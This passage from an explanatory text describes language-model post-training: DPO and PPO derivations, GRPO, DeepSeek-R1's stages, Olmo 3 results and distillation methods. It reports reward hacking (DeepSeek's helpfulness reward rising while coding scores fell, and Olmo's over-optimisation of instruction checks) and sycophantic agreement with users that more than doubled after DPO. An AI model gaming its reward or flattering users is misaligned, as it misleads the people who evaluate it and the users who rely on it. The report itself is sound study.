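The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar facts rather than a lack of capacity. Training on facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places, while training on a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

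A fine-tuned model may be able to repeat a new fact but not use it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models can fail to reverse a relation they have learned or draw a simple conclusion from it. Models often did better when the same information was in the prompt. Adding such conclusions to the fine-tuning data also helped.

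*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying old knowledge during fine-tuning only partly prevented forgetting, and suggested that this is why developers seldom use fine-tuning to add knowledge. Continued pretraining or supplying the information in the prompt is usually a better way to give a model knowledge of recent events.

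## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good responses, which someone has to supply. Preference optimisation needs only a judgement of which of two responses is better, and this is often easier to get. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each of the model's own attempts. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed how far automatic scoring could improve a model's reasoning. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

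### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, assumes that each answer has a reward r and that

probability that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

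A reward model is a language model trained to estimate these rewards. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, developers often start from the fine-tuned model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is about 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.17.

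The reward model can learn any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, including length. If judges tend to pick longer answers, the model will reward length even where the extra words add nothing. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes some precautions. DeepSeek had its V3 model judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar across the whole set of 66,000 pairs.

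### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in place, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DeepSeek also used to train V3.2's indexer. Here it measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. A larger β penalises drift more heavily. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps keep the answers varied.

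The usual method for this was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The model generates answers and the reward model scores them. A fourth model, the value model, predicts the final reward from each point in an answer. The difference between the actual outcome and the prediction gives each token an advantage A, which is positive if things went better than expected. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits:

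token objective = min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" holds it between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote the answer. Once its probability reaches 0.12, raising it further no longer increases the objective. This limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

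The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a model in training can learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The company therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

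### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same objective of reward minus a penalty. For any reward r, the model that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, π(y) is the probability the best model gives it, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the starting model gives two answers the same probability, their rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1, then the best model makes the higher-reward answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

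Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

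The developer can adjust the language model directly to lower this loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

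Training weights each update by how badly the model orders the pair, so it concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3. The probability lost by the chosen answer then goes to other answers, which may not be in the data.

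### What DPO saves and what it loses

DPO takes less compute than PPO because the model only computes the probabilities of existing answers during training, rather than generating new ones. The developer needs neither a reward model nor a value model, and can compute the starting model's probabilities once in advance. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

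DPO saves work by training on fixed data, but this is also its main limitation. As training changes the model, the preference pairs resemble its current output less. If the model develops a new fault, PPO can generate and score examples of it, but DPO has no examples to correct. The mismatch can be larger when the pairs come from other models. Developers can reduce it by generating and judging new pairs between rounds of training, though each round brings back some of the work that DPO avoids.

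Even so, pairs from other models can be very useful. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI took the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9, so the model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers even though imitating the good ones made it worse.

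However, the stronger model may also differ from the weaker one in unwanted ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Later reinforcement learning did not remove it. Pairs made from a strong and a weak model had a larger effect than pairs that a GPT model judged.

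### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For many tasks, a program can check the model's answer directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is typically 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The check may compare a number with a known solution, run generated code against test cases, or confirm that a response has the requested format.

These checks are harder to fool than a reward model, but they aren't perfect. In a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. Test cases may also miss a faulty program. When DeepSeek generated tests for contest problems, it used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, and incorrect submissions to select tests that caught mistakes. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

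Most developers pair RLVR with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. By March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was calling it the de facto algorithm for RLVR. GRPO has no value model. The model attempts each problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expected result:

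advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the three wrong ones | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, using the same kind of clipping as PPO. All tokens in an attempt get the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake in a correct attempt and later fixes it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

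GRPO seems to be more convenient than PPO rather than more effective. PPO's value model, which GRPO does without, is usually about as large as the model being trained, and its estimates are difficult to get right in long reasoning, where a later step may overturn an earlier one. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning.

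The original formula divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt's advantage is 3.87, compared with 1.00 for each success when half the attempts succeed. Without the division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.50. This is one of two biases in the formula that later developers tried to remove, and *Olmo 3* drops the division.

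The other bias concerns length. Some versions of GRPO average the loss over each answer's tokens before combining the answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, so training does less to discourage long failures. The Olmo developers average over all the tokens in the batch instead. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and say this did not make training unstable or lead to over-optimisation.

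### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first applied this method to V3's base model, without supervised fine-tuning, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model got equal rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the requested format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question.

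The model also began to write much longer reasoning, although it was not rewarded for doing so. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

To make DeepSeek-R1, a more usable model, the company trained in four stages:

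1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of reasoning examples, which DeepSeek made by having R1-Zero solve problems and then rewriting the correct solutions in a more readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning examples from the model after stage 2.
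4. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of requests, with automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated to include R1, describes stage 3 as further training of the model from stage 2. But DeepSeek says in its description of the settings that it fine-tuned V3's base model again. If so, R1 did not inherit the stage 2 model's weights and learned from that model only through the examples it generated.

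| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was nearly as good as the final model on AIME and better on GPQA Diamond. The other stages mainly made the model follow instructions and write answers that judges preferred. Fine-tuning on the first small set of examples left the model worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, but reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference.

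The final jump on AlpacaEval warrants some caution because a language model judges that test, and DeepSeek also trained its reward model for helpfulness on a language model's judgements. But human votes support the claim that the answers were good. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model, in a ranking that adjusts for style and length.

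R1 roughly matched o1 on AIME and gave other developers a recipe for doing the same. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on examples it generated. R1 improved less on software engineering, scoring 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified compared with 42.0 for V3. DeepSeek says this is because software tasks took too long to test, which limited how much reinforcement learning it could run on them.

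### Large recipes in 2026

By 2026, developers had extended reinforcement learning to environments where the model can edit files, run commands or search the web, and the reward comes after many rounds of action. Lambert cites a Microsoft AI run in which the median attempt at a software engineering task had 249 turns, while an attempt at a mathematics problem had one.

Xiaomi and DeepSeek trained separate specialists and then distilled them into one model. This approach keeps the rewards for different tasks apart during reinforcement learning. Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the other models made this way.

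Many useful tasks, such as writing a report, have no simple automatic check, so developers rely heavily on language models as graders. This lets reinforcement learning cover more tasks, but it also brings back the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models for reasoning. Developers can make grading easier by giving the grader a reference answer. The Olmo developers supplied one for some chat prompts and had the grader score others without one.

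### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* reports scores after each stage of post-training for two 32-billion-parameter models: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). The developers later extended the Think model's RL from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

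| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
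| PopQA (facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

How much a stage adds depends heavily on what came before it. On AIME, DPO and reinforcement learning together added 12 points to the Think model, even with the longer run, but almost 50 to the Instruct model. The Think model had already been fine-tuned on more than 2 million supervised examples, many with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Its scores after supervised fine-tuning therefore already include some of the benefit of the reinforcement learning other companies used to train those models.

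Reinforcement learning greatly improved mathematics and instruction following, but general knowledge barely changed. It also lowered both models' scores on PopQA and AlpacaEval from their levels after DPO, and by the end of the longer run the Think model had lost its whole gain on AlpacaEval. The mathematics scores had not levelled off when the developers ran out of computing time, so a longer run might have raised them further.

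To separate the effects of the two stages, the developers applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO. The average score across ten tests was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after adding both. The two stages therefore have partly different effects. These averages come from a single run of each evaluation, so the gap of less than a point between DPO and reinforcement learning is weak evidence that DPO is better.

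The developers also found that a model can over-optimise a check even when the check is perfectly accurate. When they trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model got better at IFEval but its answers on AlpacaEval got worse. A response can satisfy every constraint and still be a poor answer. Mixing in mathematics, code and chat prevented most of this decline. The mixture gave lower rewards during training than single-domain runs, but benchmark results were as good or better, which suggests that some of the extra reward in the single-domain runs came from exploiting the checks.

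### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model's average score can rise because it solves problems it could never solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt, or pass@1, rises from 7.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

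*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current RLVR makes correct answers easier to sample but can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, whereas distillation can extend it.

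Later work supports much of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, but the problems were fairly easy, and almost a quarter of its single attempts already succeeded. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

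Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a model fails if it runs out of tokens before it answers, even when its reasoning is sound. It counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare, and a stricter test would probably have found even fewer, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

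Other experiments found that reinforcement learning produced new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which longer training, or training on tasks that combine simpler skills, produced behaviour that the base model did not show even after extensive sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The improvement in pass@32 counts against the view that training only concentrates the model on answers it already favours. But 32 attempts may be too few to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more attempts than that to overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning.

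GRPO's formula helps explain why the results differ, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts includes a success only 1.6% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard RLVR stalls, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Partial credit also helps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that with a sufficiently detailed and correct reward, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing.

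*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small models and artificial tasks, some models could carry out every step of a solution separately but never combined them. Reinforcement learning did not help these models. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, they sometimes produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. This fits the finding in *PRISM* that reinforcement learning works much better after mid-training.

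A higher score after reinforcement learning does not by itself show that the model learned from the reward. Some Qwen models improved on mathematics tests even when their rewards were random or wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* attributes this to training on a narrow set of prompts whose correct answers the model already favoured. With a broad set, random rewards made the model worse. The Olmo developers point to another possible cause, the leak of test questions into the model's mid-training data. They removed such overlaps from a set of training problems so that others could study reinforcement learning without this complication.

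Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it can technically solve it, but no user would ever see the solution. This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps and the model can't correct its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now do a task it almost never completed before. Most of the experiments in this dispute used small models and problems with short answers, so they provide little evidence about how much reinforcement learning improves agents that work for hours.

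## Distillation

Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to search for solutions that work. Once one model, the teacher, has found them, distillation can pass them on to another, the student, with far less computation. Developers have long used distillation to turn large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. In 2026, many also use it to combine several separately trained models into one.

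### What a teacher's probabilities add

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). An average of many models, or a single very large one, often predicts best but takes too much computation to run for a large number of users. They therefore trained a small model to match the large one's probabilities, not just the correct labels. In their example, a good image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still a much larger one than "carrot". The small model can learn from these probabilities that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

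The same is true of a single token. Suppose a training text reads "She poured the milk into the cup", and the model has to predict the last word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| bowl | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| glass | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| engine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Ordinary next-token loss looks only at "cup", so both students have a loss of −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69. Distillation compares all the probabilities:

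distillation loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. The loss is 1.07 for student A and 2.61 for student B. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises student B's probability for "bowl", whereas training only on the word in the text would lower it further, because that word wasn't "bowl".

If the teacher gives one answer nearly all the probability, the other probabilities are too small to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues solved this by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 become about 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03. The student uses the same temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

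"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 when trained only on the labels, but 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After a correction for its general tendency to avoid answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

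### Three forms of distillation

With language models, developers can distil in three main ways.

| Form | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher-written text | The teacher | The tokens the teacher wrote |
| Matching probabilities | The teacher, or an existing dataset | The teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position |
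| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's judgement of each token the student wrote |

Training on teacher-written text is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer needs only the text, so the teacher can be a closed model available through an API. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities gives more information per token, but requires access to those probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, points out that the two methods have the same objective on average, since the teacher's tokens are sampled from its probabilities.

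A student trained on text written by the teacher doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, which is the usual weakness of supervised fine-tuning. If the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has less than a 1% chance of writing a 5,000-token answer without one.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and the difference becomes that token's score:

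score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the score is about −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.90, the score is about +0.4. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes replacing GRPO's single advantage per answer with this score as a one-line change.

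Thinking Machines Lab compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Training on teacher-written text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each move you make.

In one of its examples, a small Qwen model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a larger Qwen model, gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens.

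### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student has two directions:

forward KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

reverse KL = Σ q(v) ln(q(v) / p(v))

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, p, so it is large when the student assigns low probability to tokens the teacher would often generate. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, q, so it is large when the student often generates tokens the teacher is unlikely to generate.

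The difference matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose there are three possible tokens and two imperfect students.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student that spreads its probability | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Student that commits to one token | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

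Forward KL gives a lower loss to the student that covers both good tokens, even though it writes the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL gives a lower loss to the student that concentrates on only one good token. Concentrating on one good token is often more useful for a model that must produce a single correct answer, though it can make answers less varied.

Training on teacher-written text minimises forward KL. On-policy distillation, which trains on student-written text, usually minimises reverse KL, but developers can use forward KL instead. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026), a report on a small agent model, does this with the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position and groups all other tokens into one category. Keeping every probability would be more exact, but with a vocabulary as large as K2-Horizon's, a 10,000-token answer would involve about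 2.5 billion of them.

### Small models from R1 and Qwen3

DeepSeek produced the best-known distilled models in January 2025. It fine-tuned six existing models on 800,000 examples that it had also used in R1's training, making two or three passes over the data. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected it would improve them further. The table gives the results reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

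| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
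| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3's base model | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then a leading model without extended reasoning. But it did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming, so the comparison mostly shows how well mathematical reasoning transfers. The students with 14 billion or more parameters beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

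DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. It gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million in all. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

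The size of this advantage varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports benchmark averages of 71.55 for DeepSeek's distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. When the French company Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, the figures were 60.71 and 58.91.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek says R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices, on top of V3's pretraining. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher would have to pay for both. Distillation saves the most when one teacher is used to train many students, because its cost is spread across them.

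According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. The company then distilled these into six smaller models, training them first on text the larger models had written and then on-policy. Alibaba says this took a tenth of the chip-hours that the four stages would have needed.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from a similar starting point:

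| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Alibaba also reports that distillation raised the share of problems the small models could solve at least once in 64 attempts. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The teacher had already learned to solve some problems that the student could not.

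### How much on-policy distillation saves

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce Alibaba's result. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought the model's AIME score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company extrapolated from the earlier gains and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million answers in total to reach 70%.

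By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed about a ninth as much computation as the longer fine-tuning if the teacher-written answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. The company didn't run the longer fine-tuning, so these savings depend on the extrapolation.

A second experiment compared the computation needed to find a solution with the computation needed to learn it from a teacher. The company trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Because distillation could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimated that it took 50 to 100 times less computation.

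Its explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation for search. The model tries many strategies, and the reward shows only whether each attempt worked. The student needs to learn only the teacher's final strategy, and it gets a score for every token. Twenty steps of training on attempts at a single mathematics problem were enough to bring the student close to the teacher's score.

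In the experiment most relevant to model updates, Thinking Machines Lab built an assistant that needed to know internal company documents. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat, then distilled on-policy with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using general prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
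|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on the 70% mixture | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and distillation restored nearly all of it while keeping the new knowledge. A developer could add recent information to a finished model, then use distillation to repair the damage without repeating the original post-training. The company suggests alternating the two steps to keep a model up to date, but it tested only one round on one small model.

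### One student, many teachers

In these examples, a large or earlier model teaches a smaller or damaged one. But a company's best model has no stronger in-house model to learn from. Xiaomi's recipe, introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash, addresses this by creating teachers that are each better than the student at one thing.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning gives a single model general ability.
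2. Separate training runs turn copies of that model into specialists, mostly through reinforcement learning. The specialists cover areas such as coding, web search, tool use, mathematics and safety.
3. The general model then becomes the student. It attempts tasks from every area, and the specialist for each area scores its tokens.

Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward for the outcome to the teacher's score:

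advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × outcome advantage

The constant α sets the weight of the outcome reward. With the teacher's score alone, the student would learn only to match its teacher. The outcome reward also lets it learn from a correct solution to which the teacher assigns a low probability.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
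| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Xiaomi's results only partly support its claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every area. The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve tests, often by less than a point. On BrowseComp, it closed only about a third of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's. In creative writing, where the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, it got worse.

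This recipe can shorten the time between releases. If four areas each need three weeks of reinforcement learning, training them one after another takes twelve weeks, and each new stage can undo some of what the model learned in the last. Training four separate specialists at the same time takes three weeks, plus the time for distillation. This needs as much computation as before and more chips at once, but the team gets its result much sooner.

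Training specialists separately also makes it easier to replace one teacher. If the coding team finds a better reward, it can train a new coding teacher without retraining the mathematics teacher. The company still has to repeat the distillation and test every skill again, because all the skills share one set of weights. The drop in creative writing shows that a skill can get worse even when nobody meant to change it. Xiaomi also proposes using the finished student as the starting point for the next generation of specialists, and repeating the cycle.

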